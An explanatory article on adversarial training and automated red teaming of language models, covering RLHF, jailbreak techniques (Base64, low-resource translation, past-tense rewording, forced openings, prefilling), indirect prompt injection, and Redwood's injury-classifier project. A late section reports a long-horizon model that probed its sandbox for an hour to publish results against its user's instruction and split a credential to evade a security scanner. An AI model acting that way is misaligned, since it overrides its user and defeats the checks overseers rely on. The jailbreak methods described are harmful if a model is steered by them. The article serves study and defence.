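# Adversarial Training and Automated Red Teaming of Language Models

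## Feedback training, distribution shift and red teaming

Developers use adversarial training to make a machine-learning model more reliable. They search for inputs that make the model fail, then train it on those inputs until it handles them correctly. Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or situations that cause failures, and automated red teaming uses software, often another language model, to do the searching. Developers apply both adversarial training and red teaming to language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, because an assistant that behaves well in ordinary use may still give dangerous help or obey a stranger's instructions if the input is worded cleverly enough.

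### From predicting text to following instructions

In pretraining, developers adjust a language model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model is not yet an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a large pretrained model the opening of a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with fragments about other politicians, executive orders and the calendar.

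Supervised fine-tuning teaches a pretrained language model to answer requests. It still uses next-token prediction, but the training text now consists of requests paired with good responses. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts.

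Demonstrations have a limit, which is that many qualities of a good answer are hard to write down. People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. The InstructGPT contractors therefore ranked several outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. A reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single score r. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

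P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, so developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of its starting point. Lambert explains that without some such restraint, the optimisation tends to exploit the reward model's errors. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or feedback training for short. It had a large effect in 2022, when contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model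 with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Developers now run many rounds of training, take some of the feedback from other models instead of people, and add reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check.

### Refusal training

Refusal training uses the same method to teach a model what not to do. Developers include requests for harmful help in training and reward the model for declining them. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the usual form of this at OpenAI as a binary decision to either comply fully with the user's request or refuse it outright. They also show that small changes in wording can change the decision. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding version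 that asked for exactly the same information.

OpenAI's remedy, used in GPT-5, is to judge the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, h × s. A detailed dangerous answer gets no reward because s is zero. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward. An answer that stays general, or that declines and points to a lawful alternative, can score well on both. Yuan and colleagues compared two models matched except for the training method. They found the new method safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. But their roughly 9,000 test prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so the comparison provides little evidence about what a persistent attacker could find.

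### From chat to agents

In a plain chat, all the text a model reads comes from the developer, the user or the model itself. An agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, also reads text from other sources. It can open files, run programs, search the web and send messages. Lambert describes coding agents as a key commercial outlet for the newer models and says they changed how developers train those models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists other kinds, from browsers that navigate pages on their own to narrow programs that watch a site for changes, and notes that each mixes its developer's instructions with unvetted web content. Feedback training on single questions and answers covers little of this.

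### Natural and adversarial shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a model and the inputs it receives in use. It may occur naturally, without any ill intent. InstructGPT's training prompts were mostly in English, so a request in Welsh to shorten a soup recipe would have been a natural shift. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although such instructions were very rare in its training. This is encouraging, but the model did not do so reliably. A conversation far longer than any in the training data would also be a natural shift, as would a calendar tool released after training ended.

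The main InstructGPT test would not have shown much of this. It used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, which guards against memorised prompts, but those customers were using the same service, presumably for much the same purposes.

Adversarial shift arises when somebody chooses an input because it causes a failure. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a harmless example. A search program took a one-line review that advised readers to skip a film and buy the soundtrack, and changed "film" to "films". BERT, an earlier language model that the researchers were using to classify reviews as positive or negative, then changed its classification. Few readers would notice the extra letter, but the program found it because it was searching for edits that had this effect.

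The two kinds of shift need different tests. A developer can estimate the rate of natural failures by sampling real use and counting them. This gives little information about failures under attack, because an attacker ignores the thousands of inputs the model handles well and keeps looking for one it doesn't. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that newer models may well fail less often on average, but their worst case has barely improved.

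### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The user may reword the request, present it as fiction or role-play, or make it indirectly.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. In direct prompt injection, the text comes from the user. For example, a developer might instruct a school's homework assistant to offer hints and never full solutions, and a pupil might write a message that gets it to print the solutions. This is not a jailbreak, because the output is harmless, but the pupil has overridden the developer, who has more authority. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction hierarchy that OpenAI trains its models to respect. The hierarchy assigns privilege levels to the system, the developer, the user and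 the output of tools, and the model should follow the higher level when instructions conflict.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by placing instructions in text that the user's agent reads. For example, an employer asks an agent to summarise job applications, and one applicant has hidden a line in white type that tells the agent to rank that application first. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) identifies the parties as a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no authority over the agent, but the attack works when the agent treats the source's text as an instruction.

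*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that an attacker only needs to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email or a database record. The survey cites tests on commercial coding agents in which such attacks succeeded 50 to 80% of the time across model families. *AgentSys* (2026) adds that an attacker can put the same text on many pages and attack many agents without contacting any of them. The damage can go well beyond bad text, since an agent may be able to run code or change files.

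### Where adversarial training came from

The method is older than chat assistants and began with image classifiers. In the early 2010s, researchers found that they could make a classifier fail by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered each pixel in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the classifier labelled the result a gibbon.

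They found the change with one calculation. The gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the image tells, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error. The attack moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

change = ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the image)

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the result by adding up the effects of the changes to individual pixels. Each change is negligible, but an image has many pixels, so the combined effect on the output is large when all the changes push it in the same direction.

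The attack took little enough computation to use during training. At every step, the researchers computed new adversarial images against the current version of the network and gave them the same weight as the clean ones. On a standard set of handwritten digits, this training reduced the share of attacked images that the network misread from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead of chosen changes hardly helped (the error stayed between 86 and 91%), so the benefit came from choosing the changes. When the adversarially trained network did misread an attacked image, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

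That test used the same kind of attack as the training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) aimed at a broader guarantee. They fixed the set of changes an attacker may make, then trained the network against the worst change in that set, which they approximated with many small gradient steps instead of a single large one. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their digit classifier was correct more than 89% of the time, and their classifier for small colour photographs was correct 46% of the time. Eight years later, Rando and colleagues still considered this problem largely unsolved.

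### Why text is different

The method has two problems with text, and the first is the search for attacks. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) explains that an attacker cannot simply follow a gradient when the input consists of separate symbols. A pixel can become 1% brighter, but no word lies 1% of the way from "film" to "films". Rando and colleagues judged the optimisation methods adapted to text to be extremely inefficient, close to random search, and wrote that the best attacks often came from human experts. The claim about human experts is now dated. In 2026 Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained to write attacks, found more working prompt injections than human red teamers had in scenarios from a contest held in late 2025.

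The other difficulty is preserving meaning. A small enough change to an image doesn't change the right answer, because a panda with imperceptible noise is still a panda. In text, as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) note in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, a reader can perceive every change, and changing one word may reverse the meaning. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" leaves the sentence nearly identical in form but gives it quite a different meaning.

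They also measured how often the problem occurs in practice. Two leading attacks of the time replaced words with supposed synonyms. Human judges rated whether the meaning had survived on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant agreement, and the averages were 3.28 and 2.70. When the researchers tightened one of the attacks so that it preserved meaning and grammar better, its success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. Much of the apparent weakness had come from inputs whose meaning had changed, for which a different answer may well be correct. Training on examples from the original attack also made a model less accurate, while training on examples from the tightened version did not.

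For jailbreaks, researchers mostly drop the requirement that an attack be a small change to an input. A classifier's right answer depends on the picture, but some language model outputs are unacceptable whatever the user typed, so an input of any length counts as a possible attack. Rando and colleagues acknowledge an argument that this makes the defender's job simpler, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs, but they doubt it because a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers.

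### Access to the model, and the training loop

An attacker's options depend on how much of the model they can see. With white-box access, the attacker can see the weights and so compute gradients, as in the panda attack. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. The photograph classifier built by Mądry and colleagues was correct 46% of the time against white-box attacks and 64% of the time when the attacker had to prepare the images without seeing the network. Developers have white-box access to their own models, as does anyone who downloads a model with published weights. Everyone else works through a paid interface, where the company may change the model without notice, so results may not hold from one month to the next. GPT-Red's access falls in between, since it has a limited number of queries but often also receives the probabilities that the target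 assigned to each token.

Adversarial training of a language model follows a loop, whatever the level of access to the model. A person or program finds an input that might make the target model fail. A judge, which may be a person, a simple check in code or another model, decides whether the output is a failure. The developer trains the model to respond properly to that input, and the search starts again on the updated model. The developer then tests the model on held-out attacks, which never appeared in training, to see whether it learned anything general. This step guards against a failure that Wallace and colleagues describe, in which a model trained on a limited set of attacks learns to resist those patterns but remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. OpenAI's version of the loop rewards the target both for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's original task, since a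 model that refused everything would otherwise earn the full reward. The company has used successive attack models in this way to train each of its production models since GPT-5.2.

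## Why models trained with human feedback fail on unfamiliar inputs

A model can refuse nearly every harmful request in a developer's test and still answer whole classes of harmful requests that the test left out. This happens partly because feedback training improves average behaviour over a particular set of prompts, and a model with a good average can still fail often on rare prompts. Researchers have also proposed more specific causes. They have tested some by changing a model's training and inferred others from the inputs on which finished models fail.

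### An objective that averages

Feedback training usually tries to maximise the reward model's score minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β × E[KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and E for an average over prompts x drawn from a distribution D and answers y that the model writes. The model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π_θ(y|x), and π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving the same answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ on a given prompt, and is zero when they are identical. The developer chooses β, the weight of the penalty.

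The limits of this formula are easier to see with the terms for each prompt collected together. Let V(x) be the model's average reward on prompt x minus β times the divergence on that prompt. Then J is a weighted sum:

J(θ) = Σ D(x) × V(x)

A prompt that never occurs in D has weight zero, so J stays the same however the model responds to it. The penalty gives no protection, because the developer computes it only on prompts from D. It also only holds the model near a starting point that may itself be unsafe. Behaviour on prompts outside D therefore depends on how the training generalises. It often generalises well, and models refuse many reworded requests that they never saw in training, but the objective does not require this.

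Rare prompts have almost as little influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99.9% of the harmful prompts in D are direct requests and 0.1% are reworded ones, and that the model fails on 0.5% of the direct requests and 60% of the reworded ones. Its average failure rate is

0.999 × 0.5% + 0.001 × 60% ≈ 0.56%

An attacker who rewords every request succeeds 60% of the time. Eliminating all the failures on reworded requests would only lower the average failure rate to 0.50%, and the developer could get the same improvement by cutting the failure rate on direct requests from 0.5% to 0.44%. Training to lower the average therefore rewards both fixes equally, even though only the first would stop the attacker.

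More generally, if the average failure rate is ε and a class of prompts makes up a share p of D, the failure rate within that class can be anything up to ε/p. In the example this ratio is greater than 5, so the average does not limit the failure rate within the class. To guarantee a rate below 60% on reworded requests, the developer would need an average below 0.06%. A random test of 1,000 prompts would probably not reveal the problem, because it would contain only about one reworded request.

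### Competing objectives

The calculation shows that such failures can survive training, but not which inputs will cause them. An early and influential proposal is that the aims of training can conflict. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusal conflict with the other two aims. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this failure mode "competing objectives" in *Jailbroken*.

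The researchers tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, with 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming material. When they sent the requests unchanged, GPT-4 complied with 3% and Claude with none. When they told the models to begin their answers with a cheerful phrase of agreement, GPT-4 complied with 22%. Models learn to follow harmless instructions like this one, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening. In another attack, the researchers forbade the words models normally use to refuse, and GPT-4 complied with 25%.

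Each attack had a control. When the required opening was changed to "Hello!", the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%, or from seven of 32 requests to two. When the rules banning refusal words were reversed, the rate fell to zero. On Claude, the ban on refusal words worked for 16% of requests and its control for none, while neither the required opening nor its control had any effect. These counts are small, but they are evidence that the particular instruction matters, not just the extra text.

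These experiments varied the prompt but not the model. To show that a conflict in training caused the weakness, researchers would need to compare models trained with different balances between the competing aims. Wei and colleagues had no access to either model's weights or training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood, and Wei and colleagues' account as a prominent hypothesis.

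Wei and colleagues also argue that larger models will not solve the problem, because the conflict is part of the training objective. InstructGPT's objective included the penalty for leaving the starting model and a term for predicting pretraining text, so safety always had to be traded against both. This argument seems right for a fixed objective, but a developer can change how the objective weighs safety against other goals. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, whose reward does not let helpfulness make up for an unsafe answer.

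### Abilities that safety training did not cover

The other hypothesis in *Jailbroken* is that pretraining gives a model abilities that safety training doesn't cover, because pretraining uses a much larger and more varied body of text. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. Their main example is Base64, a code that computers use to write data as ordinary letters and digits. Large models learn to read it from web text, but safety datasets probably contain few requests written in it. When the researchers encoded the 32 requests and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude v1.3 with 38%.

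GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, complied with only 3% of requests and gave unclear responses to 91%, mostly because it could not read the code. The weakness therefore appeared along with the ability to read the code, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the explanation depends on a guess about what the private training data contained, and the two OpenAI models must also have differed in other ways.

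Training on one kind of attack seemed to stop that kind. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request presented as role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and it even refused a harmless request presented that way. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the study's 28 attacks still worked.

Translation exposed a similar gap. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English instructions into twelve languages and sent them to GPT-4. It complied with under 1% of the English originals, 53% of the Zulu versions and 43% of the Scots Gaelic versions. An attacker who could try each of four low-resource languages (languages with little digital text) succeeded on 79% of the instructions, compared with 11% for four widely used languages, including Italian and Hindi.

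The attack succeeded less often in Hmong (29%) and Guarani (16%), where about two-thirds of the responses were unclear. It probably works best in a language that the model knows well enough to answer in but in which it has had little safety training. Yong and colleagues say they showed how the failure happens but not why, because OpenAI has not disclosed which languages GPT-4's training covered.

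Their results also suggest that developers can close a gap quickly once someone has reported it. On the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the Base64 attack worked on 0.2% of the instructions, although these differed from the ones in *Jailbroken*.

Translation alone has since become a much weaker attack. In 2023, other researchers obtained harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo to 83% of a set of requests in Kiswahili. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tried 47 requests from the same set on newer models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, with 17% in isiZulu and 13% in Kiswahili. The test was small, and its models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were no longer the newest in 2026.

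### Refusals and the past tense

A gap in training coverage can be far smaller than a whole language. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about what people did in the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and 57% after one rewording. When the researchers allowed 20 rewordings of each request and counted any success, it complied with 88%. By the same measure, compliance rose from 0 to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0 to 27% for Llama-3 8B, a small Meta model.

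These figures are based on GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4o's figure fell to 65% when a second, stricter model was the judge, but the finding still held.

The targets included R2D2, which other researchers had adversarially trained against character strings found by automated search. Training on this one family of attacks gave it no protection against a change of tense. It failed on 98% of the requests after they were reworded in the past tense, more than any other model in the comparison.

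Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with the future tense to test whether any rewording would work. The future tense was less effective than the past tense, but it still worked for 61% of requests on GPT-4o, compared with 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So some of the effect on GPT-4o comes from rewording in general. The researchers offer two explanations for the difference between the tenses: the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models may treat questions about history as less harmful.

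The evidence for this case is stronger than for the others so far because they also changed the training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary conversation, and tested it on 50 harmful behaviours that were not in the fine-tuning data.

| Refusal examples in the training mix | Harmful requests answered after past-tense rewording | Harmless borderline requests refused |
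|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to remove the failure, and the improvement carried over to new topics. This is good evidence that the model lacked the right training data, not the ability to recognise the requests. However, part of the gain at higher proportions probably came from the model becoming more likely to refuse any request, as shown in the last column. The 2% mix is the most persuasive result because it removed about two-thirds of the failures and added only three points of over-refusal.

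The first models that reasoned before answering still had this problem. Rewording requests in the past tense raised the failure rate of OpenAI's o1-preview from 2% to 78%. According to the researchers, the summaries of its reasoning often included a warning that a request might be harmful, but the model then answered because the question was historical. However, its answers tended to be less specific, and the stricter judge counted 50% as failures.

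The newest models tested were the o1 models from 2024, so the study doesn't show how well the attack works on current systems. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) write that models remain vulnerable to past-tense and translated requests, and they attribute both weaknesses to a gap between training data and natural language. However, they cite the 2023 and 2024 experiments for this. Given what has happened to translation attacks, the old percentages may no longer hold.

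### Safety in the first few words

The objective J averages over answers as well as prompts, and the model itself writes the answers that the reward model scores. A model that has learned to open with "I cannot" almost never produces an answer that starts to comply with a harmful request and should then switch to a refusal, so the reward model rarely scores one. Human demonstrations also lack such answers, because nobody would naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse.

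In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training had mostly changed how Llama-2 and Gemma chat models begin their answers, which they called shallow safety alignment. They compared each chat model with its pretrained version by giving both 330 harmful instructions together with harmful answers, and measuring the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at every position in the answer. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

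Models learn from pretraining that a refusal normally continues as a refusal. The pretrained Llama-2 model, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. When researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%. For Gemma, it fell from 85% to 1%.

The researchers then did the reverse, giving the safety-trained models the first tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more tokens, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. Anyone who runs a published model can do this, and Anthropic's commercial interface also allowed it at the time. This effect may explain why the cheerful opening worked in the experiments on competing objectives, since that attack gets the model to write the compromising first words itself.

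Shallow training is also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six weight updates its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The fine-tuning changed the model's output probabilities most for the first few tokens of an answer.

To test the cause directly, they trained models on answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. They report that this extended the effect of safety training to later tokens and often made the models more robust to common attacks. This is one of the few cases where researchers have deliberately removed a proposed cause, here the shallow pattern, and seen an improvement.

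In a later analysis, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a reason for the pattern. In next-token training, if the model gives the correct token a probability p, the example raises that token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. At the start of a refusal, p may be 0.1, so the increase is large. Once the refusal is under way, even the pretrained model can predict much of the rest, so there is less to learn. The paper proves that updates become very small at late positions if p approaches 1 there. When the researchers measured p in two Llama models, it rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5. Updates at late positions would then be smaller but still present, so the proof describes a more extreme case than the one they measured.

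If models tend to continue whatever they have begun, as the researchers proposed, an attacker should be able to redirect an answer at any point, not only at the start. The researchers tested this by inserting a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal. Models often continued from the inserted passage even after many tokens of refusing, so longer refusals are not a sufficient defence. Training on the most damaging of several random insertions made models more resistant to this attack.

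*From Shallow to Deep* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from safe ones before the answer begins. When the model was forced to start its answer with a compliant opening, the probe's accuracy dropped to slightly above chance. The paper concludes that the model stops recognising the harmful intent. That may be so, but a probe trained at the start of the answer can also fail later because the model now represents the same information differently.

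*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described safety training in current models as shallow, though it cites Qi and colleagues for the claim. Its remedy is to have the model assess the request and record a decision before answering. In the resulting model, the changes from safety training spread across the whole assessment and were largest near the decision.

### Failures that the reward model shares

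Feedback training can fail because of errors in the reward model as well as gaps in D. If the reward model gives a high score to a harmful answer that the language model tends to produce, training makes that answer more likely, even on prompts that are common in D.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for cases in which a language model and its reward model both fail. An attacker model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a persuasive tactic into a plausible request, then writes a harmful answer and a safe one. A judge scores the language model's response to the request, and the reward model scores the two prepared answers. These scores distinguish three cases. If only the language model fails, the reward model can still correct it. If only the reward model fails, the language model is safe for now, but further training may make it unsafe. If both fail, nothing in the training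 process would detect the problem.

The researchers repaired the reward model using the cases that had fooled it, then used the repaired version to train the language model. Before the repair, 63.5% of the search's attempts found some kind of vulnerability, compared with 4.3% in a second search afterward.

That drop does not show how much the reward model had contributed, because both models had changed. A more informative comparison comes from elsewhere in the paper, where the researchers trained only the language model, using 3,000 of their prompts and the original reward model. It responded safely to 86% of the requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. When they repaired both models, the figure was 91% with 2,000 examples and 95% with 4,000. Repairing both worked better even with fewer examples, so the faulty reward model had evidently limited the language model's improvement.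 The rate of wrongly refused harmless requests was about the same, at 9% and 10%.

The experiment in *ARES* covered only single requests and used a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion, both far smaller than commercial systems. Large developers also use several kinds of reward and check them in other ways. Shared failures are plausibly common, because the two models often learn from similar text and human comparisons. However, *ARES* gives evidence for the effect of a faulty reward, not for how the fault arose.

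### Long conversations and long tasks

Conversations and tasks can also run far longer than the exchanges used in safety training. Marx and Dunaiski, who also tested single translated requests, replayed 55 conversations in which people had jailbroken other models by approaching a harmful goal in steps. In English, these conversations drew harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku in 53% of cases and from GPT-4o mini in 84%, while single English requests almost always failed.

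The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because the single requests came from a different collection and every conversation had already worked on some model. Native speakers who took over the conversations and adapted to the replies raised the average success rate from 60% to 76%. Marx and Dunaiski attribute this to better translation, but adapting to the model must account for at least some of the gain, because the rate for English, which needed no translation, also rose by 15 points.

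Models can also fail without a deliberate attack, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports. The company had built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and staff were using it internally under monitoring. It behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed, and the company paused access.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model's sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the submission.

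Earlier models gave up when they reached such a barrier, so an evaluation designed around them would have recorded safe behaviour that depended partly on their lack of persistence. The unsafe behaviour appeared with a new ability, much as the Base64 weakness appeared when models learned to read Base64.

Another incident shows how hard it is to carry safeguards over from chat to agents. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a security scanner blocked it because its code contained an access credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, and it wrote in its reasoning that this was to get past the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. Checking individual actions, like rewarding individual answers, can miss what the whole sequence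 is doing.

OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and says that training on this ability produced a model that stayed within its instructions for longer. Forgetting instructions is a plausible cause of the incidents, but the company gives no figures for the effect of this training. It also wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, and reports that improving on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. When it replayed a small set of the original situations with a new monitor that watches the whole run, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be minor, and these included an attempt to connect to other employees' computers.

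## Human attackers helped by software tools

Random sampling rarely finds the inputs that an attacker would choose, so developers began by paying people to search for them. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used this approach in a full adversarial training loop. Its researchers wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, would never make a particular kind of mistake.

### A story generator that must not hurt anyone

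*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a language model trained on fan fiction reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to any character. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counts as an injury, including illness and death. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, meaning failures that should not happen even once. The researchers chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them.

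The researchers trained a second, smaller model, a classifier, to filter the generator's output, rather than training the generator itself to avoid injuries. The classifier reads a snippet (the three sentences plus the new one) and returns a score between 0 and 1, estimating the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the generator tries again. The dangerous failure is therefore a sentence that introduces an injury but gets a low score.

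The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 snippets, about 10% of which described injuries. Injuries are rarer than that in ordinary fan fiction, so the researchers had used rough rules to pick out passages likely to contain them. One rule looked for the word "sliced" near a mention of a weapon and away from any mention of food.

### Three rounds of attack

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if its score fell below 0.05 and they believed it still described an injury. This produced 1,492 training snippets.

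In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets, changing names and details. The researchers kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, which gave them 12,514 training snippets. Human labellers found an injury in only 21% of these, compared with 46% of the handwritten ones. Many paraphrases presumably passed the classifier because GPT-3 had removed the injury, the same problem that Morris and colleagues found in synonym attacks.

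For the third round, the researchers built a rewriting tool. Contractors used it to produce 4,904 training snippets, and labellers found an injury in 62% of them. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the kinds of data collected so far.

### How the rewriting tool works

The contractor starts with an injurious snippet and edits it until the classifier no longer catches it. The tool suggests where to edit and what to write there.

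To show where, it uses a gradient. Inside the classifier, each token is represented by an embedding, a list of numbers. If s is the classifier's score and eᵢ is the embedding of the token at position i, the saliency of that token is the size of the gradient:

saliencyᵢ = ‖∂s/∂eᵢ‖

A high value means that a tiny change to those numbers would move the score a lot, and the tool highlights tokens with high values in yellow. The highlighting is only a rough guide, because replacing a word is not a tiny change.

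When the contractor clicks on a token, another language model proposes words that would fit in its place. The tool runs the classifier on each altered snippet x and lists the candidates by how far they lower the score:

drop(w) = s(x) − s(x with token i replaced by w)

This ranking measures the effect of each substitution directly. But the tool cannot detect whether the new sentence still describes an injury, so the contractor has to check this, choose a word and repeat the process.

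The researchers published the log of one 23-minute attack. At the start, a character expected to search through more than a hundred bodies in a building, and the score was 0.67. Substitutions and small manual edits lowered it to 0.066. The attacker then added a clause about finding a survivor, which raised the score to 0.11, and more substitutions lowered it to 0.0059. The final score was 0.002, but by then the prose was very odd, with the character "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies".

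### What the training changed

Ziegler and colleagues measured the average time contractors took to find a snippet that fooled the classifier. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the time in both cases. The amount of training data does not explain this, because the researchers removed an old snippet for every new one they added.

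Time to find a failure is a useful measure when failures are too rare to count. The researchers estimated that even the original classifier let through only about three injuries per 100,000 sentences. Someone reading the filtered output at random would need to check about 33,000 sentences to find one, while a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes.

Adversarial training did not reduce the number of misses on ordinary text. In a test of about 100,000 snippets that were not designed to fool the classifier, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. Two misses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The low number of misses was due more to the strict threshold used for both classifiers than to adversarial training.

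### Why a strict threshold was affordable

The final system discarded any sentence with a score above 0.0018, and so rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This hardly mattered in this task, because the generator could try up to 100 times and a story can continue in many equally good ways. Raters preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

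Other tasks have fewer acceptable outputs. If a user asks how to clean a deep cut, every useful answer mentions an injury, and a filter this strict might reject them all. An agent that needs to run a particular command can't substitute another. Even in the story task, the classifier rejected every attempt for some prompts. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their system's reliability to the threshold and leave open whether the approach would work for other kinds of writing.

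### Redwood's reassessment

*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, September 2022) reported that the team "fell well short" of its aim. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of failures on random samples, and blatant failures remained. Using the rewriting tool, a team member took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass. Ziegler also said the team regretted the positive tone of its original announcement.

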